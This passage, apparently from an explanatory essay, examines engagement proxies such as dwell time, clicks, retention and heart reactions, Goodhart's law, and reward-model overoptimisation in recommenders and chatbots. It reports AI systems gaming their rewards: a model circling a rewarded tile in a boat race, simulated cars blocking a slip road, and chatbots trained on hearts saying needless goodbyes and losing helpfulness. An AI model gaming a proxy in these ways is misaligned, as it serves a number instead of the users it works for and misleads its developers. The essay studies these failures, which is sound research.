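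Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read various articles, then trained software to predict both answers. In the main experiment, the software recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants. Some got the article it predicted they would actually most want to read, some the one they would ideally most want to read, and some a random one. Everyone then read the recommended article, including those who had not chosen to.

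The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the "actual" and "ideal" recommendations differed. All the ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

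In an experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people were less likely to choose the article that they later considered a better use of their time. This is evidence against treating a click as a sign of value. It is weaker evidence about reading time, which they don't report. Their "actual" preference also came from a survey question, so the experiment compares two kinds of stated preference rather than stated preference with behaviour.

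| Study | Behaviour | What people reported | Time after a click? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Length of app sessions | Regret | No |
| Milli and colleagues | Ten predicted actions, combined | Whether they wanted similar tweets | No, but includes lingering on a tweet |
| Epstein and colleagues | Likes, reposts and replies | Personal values | No |
| Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia | Reactions in a one-minute feed | Coins for an ideal feed | No |
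| Khambatta and colleagues | Choosing to read an article | Whether it was time well spent | No |

The search studies that paired time after a click with ratings of the page measured the relevant kind of time. But the ratings showed whether a page had met a need, which is a narrower question than whether the time was worth spending.

### Should a platform trust behaviour or reports?

Economists have usually given more weight to what people choose than to what they say. People may say what they think a researcher wants to hear, and their answers may not predict what they do. Answers can also be aspirational. Khambatta and colleagues' software was more likely to recommend personal finance tips as "ideal" reading and a paternity scandal as "actual" reading. Someone who enjoys the scandal after work but tells a survey they would rather learn about pensions may be describing the person they hope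 to become.

Khambatta and colleagues' results only partly support this objection. Participants enjoyed the "ideal" articles less, but they still felt better off once they had actually read them. On average they also said they would pay about a fifth more for the service, though nobody had to. Better evidence comes from a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, where 18 experts on content ranking agreed that using survey answers can improve retention, the share of users who remain active. If that is right, the answers capture something that affects what people later do.

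A more practical weakness of surveys is that the few people who answer may not be typical. Suppose an article satisfies 700 of its 1,000 readers, and 1% of satisfied readers and 3% of dissatisfied ones answer a survey. The platform gets seven good ratings and nine bad ones, and concludes that the article satisfies 44% of readers instead of 70%. Collecting more answers in the same way would not correct this error. Platforms can record dwell time for nearly every reader, but it may not reflect how satisfied those readers are.

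People may also fail to recognise what they say they want. Two participants in Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia's study wanted to build trustworthy, educational feeds but didn't know which news sources were reliable, so they picked attention-grabbing posts. Another pointed out that a person's preferences can change from day to day.

One objection is that it is paternalistic for a platform to decide that people's choices don't reflect what they want. An adult who watches videos for two hours may like them. Kleinberg and colleagues' model can't settle this, because it is based on the assumption that the reflective self is right. A survey could make the same mistake if its questions were only about improvement and never about fun.

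One reply is that users can set the standard themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which users chose how much weight their feeds gave to different values. The resulting feeds reflected those values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. Ranking by engagement isn't neutral either, since it favours whichever of a person's conflicting wishes they act on in the moment.

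Giving users control doesn't solve every case. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) discusses what a platform should do if it can infer that someone asking for dieting videos has an eating disorder. If research shows that such videos harm people with the disorder, following either the person's clicks or their stated wishes could harm them. The platform may be justified in overriding both, but it would need a reason beyond "this is what the user really wants", and it could be wrong about the disorder.

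Ranking by stated preference can also have side effects. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets in each person's feed this way, the new feed contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of the problem.

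It may be more useful to distinguish hasty responses from considered ones than behaviour from reports, since behaviour and reports each include both kinds. On X, reposts matched people's values quite well, but replies hardly matched them at all. In the two-selves model, people consider the whole visit when they decide to open an app, but may not when they decide to watch one more video. Time after a click is probably closer to a hasty response, because a reader has to do something to leave the page but nothing to stay on it.

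### How to separate regretted time from endorsed time

In a good study, researchers would ask a random sample of users, before they clicked a link, what they hoped to get from it and how long they meant to spend on it. They would then record how long each person spent there and ask afterwards whether that person would spend the time the same way again. Ahmed and colleagues asked about intentions only after the session, when regret could affect the answers. Asking beforehand can make people more careful, so some users should get only the later question.

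The study should also vary how easy it is to keep reading while leaving the content the same. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest doing this with breaks. People who still want to read will continue after a break, but those reading on impulse may leave. If a break cut the average visit from 60 seconds to 45 and readers were just as satisfied, they probably got little from the missing 15 seconds, whereas a drop in satisfaction would probably mean that the break had interrupted something they valued.

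Researchers could then compare satisfaction across visits of different lengths. In the model, if satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, that is a sign that the content is valuable but hard to stop consuming. A platform that caps the credit it gives for time would have better grounds for setting the cap where satisfaction starts to fall than at an average reading time.

The answers may depend on when researchers ask. Guo and colleagues cite older psychological research which found that people regret what they did more than what they failed to do in the short term, but that the reverse is true in the long term. Someone may regret an hour of videos that evening, but months later regret more that they never started a book.

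## Why can a real correlation fail once a system is optimised for it?

Longer visits tend to go with greater satisfaction, though only loosely, and this correlation describes the pages that existed when someone measured it. A system that optimises for time picks out unusual pages, or leads people to make new ones, and the correlation may not hold for those. If the measure merely contains random error, value to readers usually still rises, but by less. Value can stop rising when the errors are rare but enormous, and it falls when pages gain time at the expense of something readers care about.

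### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which a proxy can diverge from a goal. They call the simplest one regressional. An article's score depends partly on merit and partly on luck, so choosing the highest scorers selects for both. The article with the longest reading time this week is probably absorbing, but more of its readers than usual probably also left it open while they took phone calls.

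The extremal form arises when selection reaches values far outside the range where people first observed the relationship. The rule they inferred from that range may be too simple. For example, satisfaction might rise steadily for visits of up to two minutes and then level off, so a straight line fitted to ordinary visits would overrate long ones. Extreme values may also have different causes from ordinary ones. Most three-hour visits probably come from people who left the page open after they stopped reading.

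Both of these problems can arise when a platform only chooses among existing pages. The causal form requires it to change something. Interest makes people read for longer, but a platform that hid the button for closing an article would raise reading time without making readers more interested. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe interventions that do some good but make the measure less informative. In one of their examples, a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests both rise, but each becomes a worse predictor of the other.

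In the adversarial form, other people respond to the measure for reasons of their own, as when publishers pad their articles. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a story from colonial India, possibly untrue, in which the British paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. They also describe a subtler case, in which someone uses the measure to spread something else. A company that sells supplements could write long, gripping stories about illness, and a platform that ranked by reading time would distribute the company's advertising.

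The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the original law doesn't seem to be about the regressional form. The second objection is good, because the regressional form has much milder consequences than the others.

### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Suppose a platform can't see an article's value, V, and has to rely on a score, M, that includes a random error, X:

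M = V + X

V and X are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any high score is real:

average V at a given score = M / 2

The platform picks the article with the highest score out of N. With four articles, the winner's score averages 1.46, so its value averages 0.73, which is 0.73 standard deviations better than an article picked at random. The table shows what happens as N grows. Its last column is for a different kind of error.

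| Articles to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's value | Value if the platform could see V | Value with a faulty timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 0.00 |

The winner's score increasingly exaggerates its value, and the platform gets about 71% of the value it could have had, but a wider choice always helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normally distributed value (V) and error (X): the share of a high score that is real equals the variance of V divided by the sum of the variances of V and X. If the error had nine times the variance of the value, only a tenth of a high score would be real, but a wider choice would still help.

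The faulty timer works perfectly for 999 articles in 1,000. For the remaining one, it adds a random amount far larger than any real difference between articles. It is the better timer when there are few articles to choose from. With 10,000 articles, however, about ten have a faulty time, and the top-ranked article is almost always the one with the largest error, so its value is no better than average.

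If the errors in a score follow a normal distribution, which has light tails, very large errors are so rare that a very high score is still good evidence of value. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of items scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all items as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected items rises without limit.

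*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It finds that the tail determines which form applies. With the faulty timer, choosing from 10,000 articles is much worse than choosing from 100, but no worse than choosing at random.

Reading times probably have heavy tails. Yahoo's researchers worked with the logarithm of reading time because a few visits are very long. If those logarithms follow a normal distribution, the times themselves follow a lognormal one, which Kwa and colleagues give as an example of a heavy-tailed distribution. If one reader in 1,000 leaves an article open for ten hours, that adds 36 seconds to its average time. A cap removes this problem, and so does a rule that only penalises quick returns, because both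 treat ten hours the same as a few minutes. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap has a drawback when the real value has a heavy tail. Their example is a trading program, which would learn to ignore enormous gains and losses. Similarly, a few articles may matter enormously to some readers, but a capped measure can't score them higher than an ordinary good article.

The same problem can defeat the usual protection in chatbot training, which is a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. Developers usually measure that drift by KL divergence:

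KL = average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the trained chatbot's probability of giving response y, π₀(y) is the original's, and the average is over the trained chatbot's responses. Suppose training makes the chatbot give a response that scores a million points once in every million replies, which raises its average score by about one point. If the original gave such responses once in 10¹⁸ replies, as it might under a heavy tail, the KL divergence would be only about 0.00003. If the original's scores followed a standard normal distribution, the divergence would be about 500,000. A penalty on drift would therefore prevent this change if the scores were normally distributed, but not if they had the heavy tail.

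Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models mostly appeared to have light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They infer that heavy-tailed errors probably don't explain the failures other researchers have seen, and that the errors must be related to value. They show that light-tailed errors can also stop selection from improving value if the size of the errors depends on value. In their example, the score is exact for very good and very bad items but unreliable for those within one standard deviation of average. Almost every item with a very high score is then an ordinary one with a large error. They put the average value of these items at zero in the limit, but it should approach one standard deviation above average, because items at the top of the ordinary range need the smallest errors to reach a very high score. With either limit, selecting for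 even higher scores improves value very little.

### Trade-offs under limited resources

Value can fall below its starting point if raising the proxy uses up something that people need for other purposes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a recommender whose designers care about four things: advertising revenue (which they link to watch time or clicks), engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four amounts, whose squares can't add up to more than 100 because attention and screen space are limited. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

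The table follows one possible path. It assumes that no amount can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy (first two) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system gives up a little diversity and well-being for a lot of revenue and engagement, and total value rises. Later, small gains in revenue and engagement come with large losses of diversity and well-being, and total value falls. The proxy rises throughout, so designers who watched only the proxy would not notice the decline.

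Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system optimising a proxy settles into a stable state, everything people value that the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. If any of it were above the minimum, the system could trade it for more of what the proxy measures. They also give conditions under which total value eventually falls below any given level, including that at least one of the omitted things can get bad enough to bring the total that low.

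Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* argues that this second result doesn't explain ordinary cases of proxy failure, because in practice there may be a limit to how bad things can get. In Neth's example, people care about x and y equally, neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. A system that maximises x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If x and y both started at 3, people are worse off, because the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, and people are better off even though y has fallen to 0.

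Neth proposes a simpler condition. Suppose the proxy leaves out something that is now above its minimum, and any possible world with that thing at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy will then eventually make things worse than they are now. This seems a more useful test than the original theorem, since it doesn't require disasters of unlimited size. But it can't be used to predict how soon the harm will arrive, and a platform might stop maximising the proxy long before then.

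Reading time probably meets Neth's condition. A reader's day has a fixed number of hours, so each extra minute on an article is taken from sleep, work or another article. A platform that measures only time on its pages leaves out everything else the reader could have done. Moderate increases in reading time may still be worthwhile, but few people would be better off if their favourite site took up every free hour.

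Readers also often spend time on a page to get something else, such as an answer. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which a system can stay at an intermediate step or move on to the goal. After reaching the goal, it must wait a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy rewards the intermediate step with even a twentieth of the reward for the goal, the best policy can be to stay at that step forever. Suppose a site earns 20 points for answering a reader's question and 1 point for each minute the reader spends looking for the answer. If a reader who gets an answer returns with a new question only once every 100 minutes, answering promptly earns about 0.2 points a minute, while never answering earns 1. The scores are invented and a real reader would eventually give up, but the example shows how a small reward for time can outweigh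 a much larger one for success.

### Overoptimisation in experiments

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality and called its scores "gold". They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

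They fitted a curve to each of two methods, best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, the curves for the gold score R are

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Their values depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues set the original chatbot's score at zero. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so it grows slowly even when N grows fast.

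With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best of 4 responses gains 0.64, the best of 100 gains 1.00 and the best of 10,000 gains 0.81. The gain peaks at about 150 responses per prompt. A developer who generated 10,000 would generate 67 times as many and end up with a worse choice. The chatbot would still be better than it was originally, and the gain would fall to zero only at about 24 million responses.

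Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small changes, because its slope there is infinite. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced overoptimisation. Optimising a larger chatbot against the same reward model produced about the same amount of it, but they tried only two chatbot sizes.

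Gao and colleagues think that noise accounts for part of the gap between the two scores and that the downturn comes mainly from the extremal form. Their example is answer length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the chatbot will then write answers longer than those the training data covers well. In other experiments, they had seen chatbots write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

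The experiment does not test what happens when the labels themselves are wrong, which is a major problem for reading time. The smaller reward models learned from labels that were correct by definition, so every failure came from learning them imperfectly. Even a model that predicted reading time perfectly would be wrong about value whenever people stayed longer than they wanted to.

Later work supports the general pattern but shows that it has exceptions. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse best-of-N selection mathematically and find that, as N grows, true quality may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They claim that it can change direction at most once, however true quality is measured, but this is too strong. For example, if moderately high reading times indicate good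 articles, very high ones indicate padding and the highest of all indicate classics, average quality can rise, fall and rise again as N grows. The claim holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score increases.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving. A measure is a proxy if it correlates with true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy did. By this definition, the best of 10,000 responses in the example above is overoptimised but not a case of reward hacking, because it is still better than the original chatbot's typical response.

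In one test by Laidlaw and colleagues, self-driving cars in simulated traffic are trained to keep average speed high. With human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys, but the trained cars block the slip road. This keeps motorway traffic moving freely, but the cars behind them never get on. True reward fell below the base policy's in all five settings they tried, including a chatbot, whose score dropped from 16.4 to 9.2.

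They also prove a minimum for the true gain, given the correlation r between proxy and true reward under the base policy:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations. The quantity χ² measures how far the new behaviour is from the base policy, and it grows quickly when the system does things that used to be very rare. For best-of-N selection, χ² = N²/(2N − 1) − 1.

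Suppose a proxy has normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.95 with value, far higher than anyone has reported for reading time and satisfaction. The formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.71 for the best of 4 and 0.33 for the best of 100, but nothing for the best of 10,000. One terrible article in 10,000 hardly changes the correlation, but if it also has the longest reading time, strong selection will pick it. The guarantee is a worst case, because a correlation alone doesn't show whether the proxy's errors are harmless noise or a rare disaster. The noisy score in the earlier table has a correlation of 0.71 with value, and the formula guarantees nothing for the best of 100, yet the actual gain was 1.77.

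More recent experiments suggest that capable models don't avoid the problem on their own. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on simple grid games with a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one rewarded tile instead of completing laps. Training four smaller models on the visible reward raised that reward, but the hidden measure didn't improve and sometimes fell. The models weren't told the aim of the games, which is a weakness of the experiments. When the researchers told another model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, so some of the failure was probably confusion, although a third model scored 48 without any instructions.

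*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such failures come from reducing many human aims to one number, which gives very different behaviour the same score. Reading time is an extreme case, since a minute of absorbed reading and a minute of hunting for the answer both count as 60 seconds. The paper uses this explanation to organise other people's results but doesn't test them.

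### Penalising short visits or maximising long ones

A penalty for quick returns affects only pages below the cutoff. A system that maximises predicted time always prefers the page with the longer predicted time, and the more pages it has to choose from, the more unusual the winner will be. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues more generally that typical outputs avoid the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and that optimising too hard leads away from typical ones.

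Suppose a platform's articles fall into four groups, with these invented values to readers.

| Typical visit | Share of articles | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | 20% | −1 |
| 10 to 60 seconds | 50% | 0.2 |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 28% | 0.5 |
| Over 5 minutes | 2% | −0.5 |

For 98% of the articles, value rises with time spent. The last 2%, perhaps padded articles or ones that people find hard to put down, break the pattern. Articles picked at random have an average value of 0.03. If the platform first removes articles with visits under ten seconds, the average rises to 0.29.

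| Articles to choose from | Remove quick returns, then pick at random | Pick the longest visit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.29 | −0.37 |

Picking the longest visit works slightly better than the penalty with four articles but much worse with 100, because there is then an 87% chance that at least one belongs to the harmful 2%. Facebook chose from far more than 100 posts for each user, so it is unrealistic to assume that a large platform selects only weakly. Prediction errors also do more harm under the target, because the article with the longest predicted visit is often one whose appeal the software has overestimated. Overestimates above the cutoff don't affect the penalty.

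Penalising short visits is safer if they indicate disappointment, if most good pages pass easily, and if the pages that pass are ranked by something better than time spent. Short visits are more likely to indicate disappointment where clickbait is common than in web search, where even most short visits satisfied people.

Filtering out pages that readers quickly return from doesn't reduce the pressure on publishers to optimise for whatever signal ranks the remaining pages. If that signal is clicks, the platform will favour the most clickable headline among pages that hold people for just over ten seconds, and a publisher can reach that threshold by delaying the answer a little. The filter then makes each disappointed reader wait longer. A chatbot trained on such a rule could find the cutoff more precisely than a publisher can, since it gets a score for every response it tries.

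The effect on publishers also depends on the form of the penalty. A platform might demote the fifth of pages with the most quick returns instead of using a fixed cutoff. Some pages will always be in that fifth, so publishers would have to keep lengthening visits to stay ahead of one another, much as they would if the platform rewarded time directly. A platform might also subtract points in proportion to the predicted chance of a quick return, for example 10 points multiplied by that chance. Cutting quick returns from 60% to 20% of visits would then gain a publisher 4 points, and cutting them from 5% to 1% would gain another 0.4. A publisher whose page already has few quick returns could still gain by reducing them, but only a little. Under a score that counts every predicted second, the same publisher could gain as much from the tenth minute of a visit as from the first.

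## What happened when chatbots were trained on engagement?

Chai Research and Meta have both published live tests of chatbots tuned to users' behaviour. Chai got longer conversations and more returning users, but the training label that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on how many users returned. Meta's chatbot got more heart reactions, but its replies were less helpful and it sometimes said goodbye for no reason. Neither company reported asking users whether they were better off.

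### How Chai chose its replies

People use Chai's app to chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The company wanted to make these characters more engaging. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) assumed that people talk longer with a chatbot they find captivating and return to it more often, so they based their labels on users' behavior.

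The first label counts a reply as good if the user keeps talking. In the simplest version, one more message is enough, so only the last reply in a conversation counts as bad. Requiring two more messages worked better, but requiring four or eight brought no further improvement. The second label counts a reply as bad if the user presses a button to get a different one, and as good otherwise. A third label counts a reply as good only if it passes both tests.

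These labels are crude. In a conversation with 20 replies, the two-message version of the first label marks the first 18 as good and the last 2 as bad, whatever they contain. The result is the same whether the person stopped because they were bored, because dinner was ready, or because they had said everything they wanted to say. A press of the retry button is more specific because it concerns one reply, but many people who dislike a reply probably don't press it.

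Irvine and colleagues trained small reward models on 50 million partial conversations to predict the label. The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model that they had tuned on novels, because tuning on ordinary conversations made it bland. For each message, the app sent the highest-scoring of four candidate replies, a method called best-of-N selection.

Choosing from 16 candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by another 13.6%, but it also multiplied the computing required. Deliberately adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, so conversation length partly measures how fast the app is.

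### Longer conversations and returning users

The researchers then ran a 30-day test with separate groups of new users, one for each label and one without a reward model. The table shows the changes compared with the group without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Rate of retries | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
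| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The continuation label lengthened conversations more than six times as much as the no-retry label, but it raised retention only half as much. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the difference between the first two labels is probably real, but that between the second and third could be chance. All of these are relative changes. If 10% of users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 24.7% increase would make that about 12.5%. Irvine and colleagues don't give the actual rate.

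"Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users" reports a 70% increase in conversation length and a 30% increase in retention, and says that the first "translates" to the second. Its 30-day test doesn't support that link. The group with the largest increase in length had the smallest increase in retention, and the group with the 30% increase in retention had only a 17% increase in length.

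It isn't clear why the no-retry label did so well. Retries fell by about 8% in all three groups, so the explanation can't simply be that people in this group saw fewer replies they wanted to replace. One possibility is that the continuation label favours replies that prompt an answer, such as questions or cliffhangers, and people respond to these without enjoying them much. Irvine and colleagues published no examples that would test this. Their paper also reads like an unfinished draft, with an "X" in place of several numbers.

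A retry is the closest chatbot equivalent of a quick return, because the user has just rejected a reply. Chai's results therefore give some support to penalising rejection instead of rewarding length, as does another of its tests. In that test, the app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. Reward models that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars, or at least three, lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%. One that predicted whether a reply would get four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding poor replies matters more than finding the best ones.

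Neither conversation length nor retention measures a chatbot's value to its users. Length is a particularly doubtful measure. In the chat logs examined in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations went on for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Retention is somewhat better, because a person who returns the next day has decided again to open the app. But people also return out of habit or loneliness, so a chatbot that made them lonelier could still have high retention.

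### Meta's heart reactions

Meta chose a rarer and more deliberate signal, the heart that users of its general chatbot, Meta AI, can add to a reply by pressing and holding it. They do so for about one reply in 1,000. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's researchers trained the chatbot to earn more hearts. The researchers chose this signal because it is clearly positive, because Meta has enough users to collect plenty of hearts, and because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They don't claim that a heart measures satisfaction directly.

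The last reason is weaker than it looks. Han and colleagues found that people who hearted 10 percentage points more of the chatbot's replies had 8% higher odds of retention. But people heart only 0.1% of replies on average, so 10 points is a hundred times the average. The most successful version of the chatbot raised the rate of hearts by 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%. The correlation probably reflects a few people who like the chatbot a lot and give it many hearts.

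To predict hearts, the researchers trained a classifier on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation and the reply that followed. Hearts were so rare that the researchers included extra examples of them, making up 10% of the training data. Given one reply that received a heart and one that did not, the classifier scores the first higher 85% of the time.

They combined this score with two others, for helpfulness and safety, both from models trained on paid annotators' judgments. In each round of training, the chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt, and the researchers trained it further on the reply with the highest score. Chai had used best-of-4 selection only to pick a reply to send, but here each round changed the chatbot that wrote the next replies. A penalty for drifting from the original chatbot limited the change.

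The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then tested the three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions in the live test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
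| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Per million replies, the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts and the other two models about 1,097 and 1,280. The gain of about 28% is well established, but the gain of about 9.7% is uncertain and could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 19%.

Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%. Percentages are hard to interpret here because the score has no natural zero. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of replies, under the assumption that

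P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The gap between 1.53 and 1.28 implies that the baseline's reply would win about 56% of comparisons with the most heavily optimised version. For the middle version, the figure is about 52%. These estimates are rough because they treat the average scores as if they belonged to a single pair of replies, but they suggest a noticeable loss for the most heavily optimised version and a slight one for the middle version. The paper's claim that the training maintained helpfulness and safety is overstated for the version that produced the 28% gain.

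Safety declined slightly because the classifier gives refusals low scores. People seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it should refuse. The researchers tried to filter such examples out of the classifier's training data, but this made little difference.

The chatbot's tone changed most. Its replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The classifier was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. The result may well have been better for people who wanted encouragement, but people who asked factual questions had less to gain, and the helpfulness scores suggest that they may have received less helpful answers.

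### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Both versions trained on hearts tended to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and said "bye" more often. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times in a row, and the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye and wished them well each time. In another, a high-scoring reply to a greeting was that it had been nice to chat.

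The cause was in the training data. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation they have enjoyed, and the last reply is often a farewell. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have received a heart. A good conversation led to both the farewell and the heart, but the classifier could learn only that the two go together. Saying goodbye earlier doesn't make the conversation any better. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, and it would have happened even if every heart had been sincere.

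Farewells probably explain little of the gain in hearts, however. In the most heavily optimised version, about 20,800 more replies per million contained "bye" than in the baseline. If each of those had twice the average chance of a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Farewells in the wrong place presumably earned fewer. The warmer tone is the obvious candidate for the rest. The farewells were easy to notice because they were ridiculous, but a change in tone that earned hearts without helping anyone would be much harder to find. The researchers found the changes in tone by reading examples and running a sentiment classifier, a method they admit doesn't scale.

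Chai's continuation label would have had the opposite effect. It counts the last replies in a conversation as failures, so it penalises farewells and rewards whatever keeps the user typing, including follow-up questions. The same sentence can be among the best replies under one engagement signal and among the worst under another, and neither signal depends on whether the user was ready to stop.

The way Meta combined its scores may have made the problem worse. Each score had its own set of prompts, so a reply that scored well on hearts didn't also have to score well on helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when a reply is also very helpful, which should still allow a farewell when the user expects one. They had not tried this, but they did lower the heart score's weight. In the middle version they saw no repeated goodbyes, although "bye" was still almost three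 times as common as in the baseline.

### Ten models that nobody had optimised for hearts

Han and colleagues also use the classifier to predict how people will react to a new version of the chatbot before release. They scored ten earlier versions' replies to the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when Meta tested it on users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a high correlation.

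None of the ten versions had been trained directly to raise the score. They differed because Meta had changed the chatbot for other reasons, so a version with a higher score had presumably become more likeable. A version trained on the score can raise it in ways that those ten never did, such as saying goodbye to people who have just said hello. The 0.95 is evidence that the score can compare ordinary updates, but not that it stays accurate when a chatbot is trained to raise it.

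In the live tests, the score rose by 18% and 33% in the two versions trained on it, and hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The classifier still correctly predicted that hearts would rise, though two versions are far too few to establish a correlation. In this experiment, predicted hearts remained a reasonable guide to real hearts while helpfulness declined. A better classifier would have predicted the same hearts more accurately, so it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the decline in helpfulness.

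This also limits the score's use as a test for new releases. Han and colleagues suggest blocking any version that scores lower than the current one, but a new version that was more accurate and less effusive might fail that test. They recommend combining the score with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

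### Writing models trained on clicks

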